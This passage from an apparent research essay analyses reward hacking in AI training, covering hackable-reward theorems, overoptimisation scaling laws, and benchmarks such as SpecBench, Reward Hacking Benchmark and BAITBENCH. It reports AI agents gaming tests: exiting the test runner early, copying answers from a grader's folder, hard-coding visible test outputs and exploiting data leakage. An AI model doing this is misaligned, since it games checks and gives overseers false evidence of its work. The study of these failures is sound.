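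Exploits became 40 times as common while correct programs became only 2.5 times as common, although both earn the same reward. One possible reason is the mix of tasks, as in the earlier example with an easy task and a hard one. Another is that exploits can carry over between tasks better than solutions do. A correct solution to one task rarely solves another, but a program that shuts the test runner down early with exit code zero passes whatever the task is, so rewarding it on one task can make it more common on all of them.

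### Hackable pairs of rewards

Whether a higher score can go with a worse result is a question that mathematicians can ask about any two rewards. The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let $R_1$ be a reward that expresses exactly what the designers want, and $R_2$ the reward that the scoring procedure gives. $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are the average totals that a policy $\pi$ earns under each. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

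$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

A change from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the score and lowers what the designers care about. In the table, this happens between the second row and the third, where the pass rate rises from 90 to 95 per cent and the share of correct programs falls from 50 to 30 per cent. Between the first row and the second, both rise. So a pass can lose nearly all its value as evidence before any hacking in this sense occurs. Hackability concerns how two rewards rank whole policies, whereas the indicated sense concerns what a score shows about a single program.

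Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable relative to the owner's values, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two plans in the wrong order, although it gives some unequal plans the same score.

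That second reward is safe only if the robot's plans involve no randomness. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic. It scores 1, and its work is worth 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. On average it scores 0.9, but its work is worth 1.9. The robot whose work is worth less gets the higher score, so the reward is hackable once plans can include probabilities.

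Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule for any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every slight adjustment of its probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose at random, contains an open set, and so does the set of all policies that score within some fixed margin of the best. Excluding low-scoring policies therefore does not avoid the result.

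A short geometric argument shows why. A policy's average total is a sum over situations and actions, in which each reward is multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that situation. We can therefore treat $R_1$ and $R_2$ as arrows in a space of frequencies, counting only the directions in which policies can differ. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the arrows, and move the frequencies a little in the direction

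$$v=\frac{R_1}{|R_1|}-\frac{R_2}{|R_2|}.$$

A step along $v$ changes $J_1$ in proportion to $R_1\cdot v=|R_1|(1-\cos\theta)$ and $J_2$ in proportion to $R_2\cdot v=-|R_2|(1-\cos\theta)$. Unless $R_1$ and $R_2$ point in the same direction, the step therefore raises $J_1$ and lowers $J_2$. Because the set is open, a small enough step stays inside it.

With a finite set of policies, there may be no policy at the end of that step. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward then forms an unhackable pair with at least one other reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Their proof turns the arrow gradually until two policies that differed in value first become equal. The new reward has then lost a distinction but has not reversed any. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in this theorem. If the frequencies of all the policies lie on one straight line, as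 they must when there are only two policies, every reward rises along the line, falls along it or stays constant, so it can't lose one distinction and keep the others. The corrected theorem excludes such cases, and the broader conclusion still holds.

The result about stochastic policies probably doesn't strictly cover language models, even though they choose their words at random. A network has far fewer parameters than there are texts it might have to continue, so it can't make every slight adjustment independently. But a pair of rewards is still hackable for the network if one small change to its parameters raises the average score and lowers the average quality, and it would be surprising if no such change existed.

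Calling a pair of rewards hackable means only that hacking is possible, though, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. A pair counts as hackable even if the rewards disagree only about a behaviour that the training reward scores low and the designers would value highly. As they put it, a robot that learns to wash dishes won't happen to solve climate change along the way, so it does no harm that its reward ignores climate change. The theorem also can't support a claim of indeterminacy, because it compares a policy's value under two rewards and so applies only where both, including the one that expresses what the designers want, are already definite.

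### How the tails of the error decide the outcome

The theorem does not establish how likely harm is when selection becomes stricter. For graded scores, such as a program's speed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that this depends on the largest errors in the measure. They write the score as $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is an error independent of it, and examine what happens to $G$ as the selector keeps a shrinking top share $\alpha$.

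Large errors matter because they affect how much we can infer from a single score. Suppose $G$ lies between 0 and 1 and the error has probability density $f$. A score of $m$ then favours the best possible candidate over the worst by a factor of $f(m-1)/f(m)$. The table gives this factor for three illustrative distributions.

| Distribution of the error | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
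| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 403 | 22,026 | over $10^{16}$ |
| Exponential, $f(x)=2e^{-2x}$ | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Power law, $f(x)$ proportional to $x^{-3}$ for $x\geq1$ | 8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |

If errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality. If they are exponentially distributed, a score of 10 is no stronger evidence of quality than a score of 2. If they follow a power law, huge errors are common enough to explain almost any extreme score, so a score of 10 is weaker evidence than one of 2.

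El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results follow the same pattern. When the goal is uniform and the error exponential, the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates becomes exactly zero beyond a certain point, and the average quality of those candidates stops rising. With the exponential distribution in the table, it settles at about 0.66, compared with 0.5 for the whole pool. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, since further selection is useless but harmless. When goal and error are both normal, the correlation also tends to zero, but it stays substantial as long as, roughly,

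$$\alpha>e^{-1/(2\varepsilon^2)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a selector can keep only one candidate in about 270,000 before reaching that point. Even then, the average quality of the selected candidates continues to rise.

If the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the correlation between score and goal turns negative among the top candidates, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law. Candidates just above the cut-off tend to be there partly because of their quality, while those far above it are there almost entirely because of error. Stricter selection therefore discards the better candidates. Because the error is independent of the goal, average quality then falls towards that of the whole pool but not below it.

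El-Mhamdi and Hoang also describe a worst case in which large errors are most common among the worst candidates, so average quality can fall without limit. This case fits exploits better than the assumption that error is independent of quality, because a program that fakes its results usually does none of the work. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) aims to analyse Goodhart's law without assuming independence.

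Errors of this kind belong to a wider classification that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2018 and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In regressional Goodhart, the measure differs from the goal by some error, so selecting for the measure partly selects for the error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range no longer holds at the extremes. In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the measure may not advance the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the measure. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, warn that one can't tell from a falling result alone which of these is occurring.

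### Measuring overoptimisation

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and developers can use its output as a reward. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a fixed proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

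They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers to a question and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This puts the resulting policy at a distance of $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ from the starting policy. The other way was reinforcement learning. Writing $d$ for the square root of the distance, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

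$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and $\alpha$ no longer means the top share of a pool. The gold score rises from 0 to a peak and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ sampling, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, with a height of $\beta d$.

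Some invented constants illustrate the shape of these curves. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, best-of-$n$ sampling reaches its highest gold score, 1, at $d=2$, which takes about 150 answers per question. At $d=3$, which takes about 22,000 answers, the gold score falls to 0.75. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the gold score peaks at about 1.36 when $d\approx2.7$ and falls back to 0 at $d\approx7.4$.

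Gao and colleagues print the answers selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 attempts, the answer with the highest proxy score was a sponge (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). With 100, it was a sentence about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). With 30,000, it was a pothole, which had the highest gold score, 0.55. The smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions.

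Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores fell more slowly. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, although the larger policy might have been expected to exploit the proxy sooner.

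Regressional Goodhart can't by itself explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent normal noise, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points of gold score, where $X$ is the gold score and $Z$ the noise. That fraction is always positive, so the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. As training proceeds, the policy writes answers less and less like those in the proxy's training data, and the proxy judges them badly. This is plausible, but they did not test the mechanism separately.

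The main limitation of the experiment is that the "true" reward came from another model, the gold model. The results show how one model's scores relate to another's, but, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, they can't show how far the gold model departs from what people want. A follow-up paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), has a similar weakness. It finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences without a separate reward model, but it uses GPT-4's judgements as its measure of true quality.

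*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful. Gao and colleagues successfully predicted the curve beyond their data, but only because they had gold scores for the earlier part of it. Developers without an independent measure of quality can't fit the curve, so they don't know where it peaks.

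### How much a reward model's data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They imagine that the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given question. A policy that relies on $M$ comparisons and stays within a distance $K$ of its starting point can then improve average quality by at most

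$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and give no information about the rest. The best of $N$ normal draws is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean, so even a perfect choice among the compared answers is on average only modestly better than the mean.

Because of the logarithm, extra data helps little. If every answer were relevant to every question, 300,000 comparisons would allow a gain of at most about $5.2\sigma$, and ten times as many would raise the limit only to $5.6\sigma$. Once the policy has moved a distance of about $\ln(pM)$, the comparisons can't guide it to anything better, although its score may keep rising.

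Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, which labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 questions. They trained proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. A curve of the predicted form accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. The gold reward is again a model, and the theorem limits the possible gain but does not predict the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. The theorem does explain why the indicated sense of a learned reward must fail at some point, since a finite set of comparisons can distinguish good answers from bad ones only to a limited degree.

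### Visible and hidden tests

With software, experimenters can replace the gold model with a second set of tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. An agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps. It sees a written specification and visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The experimenters then run hidden tests that combine those features. They measure reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one. The language models don't change during the experiment. Optimisation pressure comes from a search that keeps and develops candidates that do well on the visible tests.

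Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect visible score, but their hidden scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores was larger on larger tasks. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th-percentile gaps, and it rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though the fit was loose ($R^2$ = 0.21). More capable models had smaller gaps, so a change of policy can make a passing score either more or less informative.

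In one search, selection discarded a better program. The agent had to build a C compiler, and at one point it had written a genuine one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a 2,900-line lookup table that recognised the visible test programs and returned their stored outputs. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it because of its higher visible score.

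Such blatant exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results could not find columns that its code for joining tables had created. Building features this way counts as an exploit, though the agent may not have been trying to cheat.

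The clearest figures on the effect of more steps come from an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix. Agents had 100 steps to speed up 43 pieces of GPU code. The visible measure was the speed of the code by itself, and the hidden one was whether a complete training job ran faster with it. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Most of the real gains came early. On the 30 SpecBench tasks, the gap grew with more steps for some agents and search methods and stayed roughly level for others. Longer searches did not reliably remove it.

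A gap can also appear without optimisation against the visible tests, because the hidden tests cover cases that the visible ones miss. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for another project, using a different test suite. It passed 97.8 per cent of SpecBench's visible tests, although nobody had optimised it for them, and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones, about half of which came from the suite used in its development. Nearly all its failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected. The growth in the gap from 26.4 to 57.8 points is therefore better evidence that pressure matters than the size of any single gap, because the two measures stayed the same and only the number of steps changed.

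### Training against process reward models

SpecBench leaves the language model unchanged, whereas Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small one with 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks came from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students. In each run, the language model's only reward was the score from one of two fixed process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning and not just the final answer. Tiwari and colleagues checked the final answers separately.

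One reward model, from the Skywork family, estimates the chance that the reasoning will lead to a correct answer. The policy's average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 3 or 4 per cent. To find out why, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, and the average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 per cent, depended on style. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the rest to content, but the higher reward for content need not mean better reasoning, since accuracy stayed near zero.

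The other reward model, from the Qwen family, detects the first mistake, and the reward was the lowest score it gave any step. Within 100 updates the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward kept its meaning in the computed sense, because a high score still meant that the reward model had found no mistake, and that sentence contains none. But the absence of mistakes indicated progress only while the policy was still attempting the problems.

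The experiment also shows why developers can't settle what a reward indicates before training. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions, the scores from a larger Skywork model usually changed by less than 0.1, which made it look insensitive to style. When they reworded solutions from a policy trained against a smaller Skywork model, that model's scores changed by 0.169 on average. The comparison is only suggestive because the two tests used different reward models, but we would expect this difference if training had moved the policy towards the particular styles that the reward model was sensitive to.

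Because the policy was small and the problems very hard, accuracy started low and could not fall much. The results are therefore better evidence of how far a reward can rise without any improvement than of how much it can damage a capable policy.

### Uninformative or indeterminate

A neural reward model's computed sense is hard to describe because nobody can tell what the model computes by reading it, as they could with a short test program. Its computed sense is still determinate, because while the model's parameters stay fixed, the same text gets the same score, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

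The indicated sense also has a definite value at each stage, provided that the intended quality is definite and we specify the policy and tasks. In the invented example, the value is 95 per cent, then 56, then 32. Developers could estimate each value by inspecting a sample of passing programs, and a larger sample would give a better estimate. A pass doesn't indicate a single thing over the whole course of training, but a value that varies with the policy can still be definite for each policy, just as temperature varies through the day but is definite at any given time.

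When the reward is fixed, a new exploit is only a new input to the same reward function, so it does not create the need for a new measure on which the arms-race argument depends. The exploit can make a high score provide almost no evidence, and developers may not notice. Even then, there is a fact about what the score shows.

A changing strategy can, however, make existing vagueness matter more. Optimisation tends to produce unusual programs, and designers are less likely to have decided how to judge those. The compiler that accepts invalid programs, for example, might seem correct to someone who only wants to compile working code, but not to someone who relies on a compiler to catch mistakes. Suppose that 15 of the 40 programs counted as exploits in the second row of the table are undecided cases like this one. The chance that a passing program is correct then has no exact value, but it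 lies between 56 and 72 per cent. At the start of training, with one clear exploit among 21 passes, the designers' indecision made no difference. They can close this gap in what they intended by deciding what a compiler should do with invalid code.

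## Rewards repaired after each exploit

When designers notice an exploit, they usually change the reward function so that the exploit no longer scores well, then resume training. If the optimiser finds another exploit, they repeat the process. Each exploit therefore adds something to the function, whereas under a fixed reward it would only be a new input to the same function. This repeated repair is the closest match in AI training to Brandon's schema for fitness, whose correction term seemed to need a new argument for every new strategy. How close the match is depends on whether designers have to keep adding repairs.

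### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that under certain conditions an AI will find a similar exploit after its reward is repaired. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site he helped to found, describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files and tells jokes. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin. It turns to cocaine, and then to designing a drug that is on no list of banned drugs. Once the programmers penalise giving people any psychoactive drug by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After each repair, the AI behaves well until its options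 expand.

If $U_0$ is the original goal and $P_i$ is the $i$th penalty, then after $n$ repairs the AI pursues

$$U_n=U_0+P_1+P_2+\dots+P_n.$$

$U_0$ still gives a high value to anything that works like heroin, so the best option left after a repair is likely to be very similar to the blocked one, differing just enough to avoid the penalty.

Arbital lists three conditions under which an AI blocked from one option will find a similar one. First, the AI must be searching for whatever meets some criterion, so that a similar option can meet it too. Second, the space of options must be too rich for anyone to list the similar ones. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because anyone can check that no other square works almost like the centre. Third, the designers must be unable to state exactly what they want. Chess has too many complications for us to list the good moves, but its rules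 define checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning.

Training on code meets the first two conditions, because it favours any program that passes and there are too many possible programs to list. Whether it meets the third depends on the task. For sorting a list, designers can check that the output contains the same items in ascending order. That check is right for every program, so no new way of sorting will require a repair, although a program could still interfere with the software that runs the check. Nobody can write an equally complete check for "fix this bug without breaking anything else".

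Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied that designs of the form "maximise this, but not in the following ways" are so plainly unworkable that he didn't expect reasonable people to build them. Yudkowsky suspected that the designs Christiano preferred would turn out to involve a similar search. Developers do repair rewards piecemeal, however. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes the usual response to reward hacking as finding an exploit, patching the reward model and repeating.

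In Yudkowsky's story, the list grows partly because the AI keeps gaining new options. If the options stayed the same, and each repair removed at least one exploit and created none, the list would eventually end, because only finitely many programs fit within a given length. But it could still be far too long to finish in practice, since there are about $10^{198}$ strings of 100 keyboard characters. Progress therefore depends on how much each repair covers. Suppose each repair blocks half of the exploits that a policy would otherwise write, and the next round of training multiplies the rest by some factor. As long as exploits are rare, they become rarer over successive rounds if the factor is below two and more common if it is above two. Preventing programs from accessing the test runner removes a whole family of exploits, while blocking one exact program hardly helps.

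Repairs can also make the designers' intention more definite. The programmers in the story have to word one penalty so that the AI doesn't try to shut down the better parts of psychiatric hospitals. They may never have considered that case, and handling it makes them decide part of what they mean by "forcing drugs on people".

### What a finite evaluation leaves out

Repairs might also never end because every evaluation omits something that matters. Wang and Huang describe a piece of work by $N$ separate qualities, of which the evaluation scores only $K$. The system divides a limited amount of effort among them, with diminishing returns to each. Let $w_i$ be the importance of quality $i$ to the designers and $r_i$ its weight in the reward. The system behaves as if the weight of quality $i$ were

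$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation scores } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the score drives its behaviour rather than the designers' aims.

Every scored quality gets extra weight from $\lambda r_i$, so the unscored ones have the lowest weights relative to their importance. Wang and Huang prove that, if every quality gets some effort, the system puts less effort into each unscored quality than the designers would choose, so its work is worth less to them. They adapt a 1991 theorem by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about employees, who shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure.

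To see what a repair does in this model, suppose that correctness, security and readability matter equally ($w_i=1$), that each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, that $\lambda$ is 0.5, and that the reward gives a weight of 1 to each quality it scores.

| Qualities scored | Effort on correctness | Effort on security | Effort on readability | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 67% | 17% | 17% | 1.63 |
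| Correctness and security | 44% | 44% | 11% | 1.67 |
| All three | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.73 |

Scoring security raises the total value but reduces the effort on readability from 17 to 11 per cent. A repair can therefore make another fault worse even if the system has learned nothing new. In this example, the repairs end when the evaluation scores all three qualities.

Wang and Huang also claim that developers can predict which qualities will get too much effort by checking which ones the reward weights more heavily than the designers do, but this does not follow from their model. Suppose the reward weights correctness at 4, security at 1.2 and readability at 0. Security's weight is higher than the designers' weight of 1, but it gets only 16 per cent of the effort instead of the ideal third, because correctness crowds it out. A prediction has to compare each quality's weight with those of the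 others.

They expect coverage to get worse as AI systems use more tools. If a fraction $\alpha$ of all pairs of tools interact in ways that matter, then $T$ tools bring at least

$$N(T)=T+\alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

qualities to check. With $\alpha=0.2$ and a budget for checking five qualities per tool, developers could cover up to 46 per cent of them with 100 tools, but only 5 per cent with 1,000. One could object that a single test of the final result checks many interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that one score gives the system only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is. But in their own model, the designers' goal is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. A score equal to that sum would lead the system to divide its effort exactly as they want. What matters is which qualities affect the score, not how many numbers the evaluator returns.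 Some omissions are still likely, because nobody knows how to build a score that reflects everything designers care about.

The theorem supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests, because its model includes failures such as neglecting readability but not ones such as faking a test result. Like the theorems on hackable rewards, it assumes that the designers have a definite true objective, so it can't show that a reward's meaning is indeterminate.

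### When retraining settles down

Wang and Huang's model covers a single period, so it can't show whether a series of repairs converges. Performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, deals with this question for predictions that change what they predict. For example, if a bank favours applicants with several credit cards, people open more cards, and the bank has to retrain its rule on applicants who are responding to the old one.

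Rewards can have the same effect. Suppose that a reward favours length, so policies pad their answers with useless text. The designers respond by deducting marks from every answer, based on the average amount of padding in the previous round. Policies add 100 words of padding in any case, and to win back lost marks they add $e$ more words for every word that the deduction assumes. If $\theta_t$ is the deduction in round $t$, in hundreds of words, the next one is

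$$\theta_{t+1}=1+e\,\theta_t.$$

With $e=0.5$, the deduction goes from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and settles at 2. With $e=1.5$, it goes from 0 to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, and keeps growing. A deduction of −2 would stay at −2, but from any other starting point the deduction moves further from −2 each round. If $e=-1$, so that each word deducted removes a word of padding, the deduction alternates between 1 and 0, because the designers drop it once the padding has gone and the padding then comes back.

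A rule is performatively stable if retraining on the data that it brings about yields the same rule again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, restates the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable rule if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the rule. The loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction, $\gamma$ is its least curvature as a function of the rule, and $\beta$ limits how fast its slope changes when the rule or the data change. For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the response must be below 1, which agrees with the padding example. If any of these conditions fails, the theorem gives no guarantee, although retraining may still converge.

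A stable rule can still track the intended quality badly. When the padding example settles, the deduction matches the padding exactly, but every answer contains 200 words of padding, twice as many as before the repairs began. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable rule can even have the highest possible loss on the data it brings about. For example, let $\theta$ lie between −1 and 1, let the loss be $\theta^2/2-z\theta$, and let the data move to $z=0.75\,\theta$. Retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75 each time, so it converges to 0, the only stable rule. But each rule's loss on the data it brings about is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at 0.

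Retraining converges more easily if some of the data does not respond to the rule. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the strength of the response is then scaled by the fraction of the data that responds. In the padding example with $e=1.5$, suppose half of the answers come from people who always add 100 words. The average padding is then $1+0.75\,\theta$, and the deduction settles at 4 instead of growing without limit. Outside changes can still move the stable point between rounds, so retraining may have to keep following it.

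### Four rounds of retrained reward models

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated repair directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model; theirs had 7 billion parameters. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose between them, and the experimenters trained a new proxy reward model on those choices. They then trained the policy against that proxy. Each repair therefore covered the answers the policy had come to write rather than a single exploit.

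The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved about 200 units from its start, on the logarithmic measure of distance used earlier. By the fourth, policies retrained from the original starting point kept a positive gold score even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth with every method Wolf and colleagues used.

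Training each reward model on data from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the larger amount of data. Old comparisons also don't change when the reward model does, so they may have stabilised the process, as unresponsive data does in the theory.

The policy did not always recover after the reward was repaired. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero. Restarting from the original policy avoided this, but discarded any useful training the policy had received.

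A reward model would be stable if retraining it after a policy had trained against it left it unchanged. The convergence theorem doesn't explain the improvement, because it assumes a limit on how much the policy changes in response to a change in the reward model. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in a reward model can cause a large change in the best policy, so this assumption generally fails. Their results show progress over four rounds in small models, but not whether it would continue. The conditions were also favourable, because the gold model gave consistent answers throughout, so every repair aimed at the same target.

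### Closing loopholes in agent tasks

The evidence about agents covers only a single round of repair. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models tasks such as searching logs and speeding up code, in an environment with ordinary weaknesses. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. It found the answers in a folder used by the grading software and copied them. This took two steps instead of the roughly eight needed to solve the task honestly. The run counted as correct, but Thaman also recorded it as an exploit.

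He then hardened the environment by restricting which files the agents could read, protecting the grading software, checking each step and varying intermediate results. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of runs, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. Protecting the grading software and restricting file access helped most. With the answer folder removed, o3 solved the log task without an exploit. Broad repairs can therefore close many loopholes at once without making the tasks harder to solve.

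But the models were not trained against the hardened version, so the experiment measures how well the repairs stop existing strategies. It does not show what new exploits an optimiser would find. Thaman expects diminishing returns from hardening as models become better at finding subtle exploits, unless designers keep improving the environment.

Another of his results suggests that a repaired scoring procedure that seems sound on easy tasks may be less reliable on harder ones, even without a new exploit. He made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but left the same exploits available. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 1.8 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, went from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent. The increases for individual models with near-zero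 rates could be chance, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be. An honest success took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones, so shortcuts saved more work on the hard tasks.

Designers may also try telling a system not to cheat while leaving the scoring alone. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested this on seven agents that built statistical models to predict numbers or labels from tables of data. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on hidden data. In one task, each row came from some entity $e$, such as a person or a device, and the number to predict was

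$$y=\beta^{\top}x+b_e+\text{noise}.$$

An agent could learn the first term from the features $x$. The offset $b_e$ was unrelated to the features, but the same entities appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up an entity's earlier values and average them. That was useless on the hidden test, where all the entities were new.

Agents hacked the reward in 57.1 per cent of runs, according to the average of two language-model judges. Half of the runs had a validity rule in their instructions that warned against such shortcuts, which lowered the rate from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3. Having agents assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made little difference: they hacked the reward in 56.3 per cent of runs with this step and 55.6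 per cent without it.

Six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned their own method in most of the runs that both judges classified as hacking. Ignorance of the validity rule was therefore probably not the main reason for hacking. The rule left the public score unchanged, so the shortcut was rewarded as much as before. Thaman's hardening, which removed opportunities for exploits, cut them by 88 per cent, whereas the validity rule cut them by about 10 per cent. The gap is large, although the tasks and models differed too much for an exact comparison.

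### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Designers who find exploits in an evaluation also have to decide how to count the affected results. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave time horizons of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated.

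Counting cheating attempts as failures gives the lowest estimate of a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Counting them as successes gives the highest, and leaving them out gives something in between. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, of which 40 succeed honestly, 30 involve cheating and 30 fail. Its success rate is 40 per cent if the cheating attempts count as failures, 70 per cent if they count as successes and 57 per cent if they are left out. Tasks of that length are beyond its horizon in the first case and within it in the other two. If success declines only slowly as tasks get longer, a moderate change in the success rate can change the horizon a great deal.

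Each way of counting gives a definite number, but the numbers measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as intended, while counting it as success measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means. Neither directly measures what the model could do if it didn't cheat. The model might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly, so counting them as failures may understate its ability. Leaving the attempts out is reasonable only if those tasks were about as hard for the model as the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat more when honest work is difficult.

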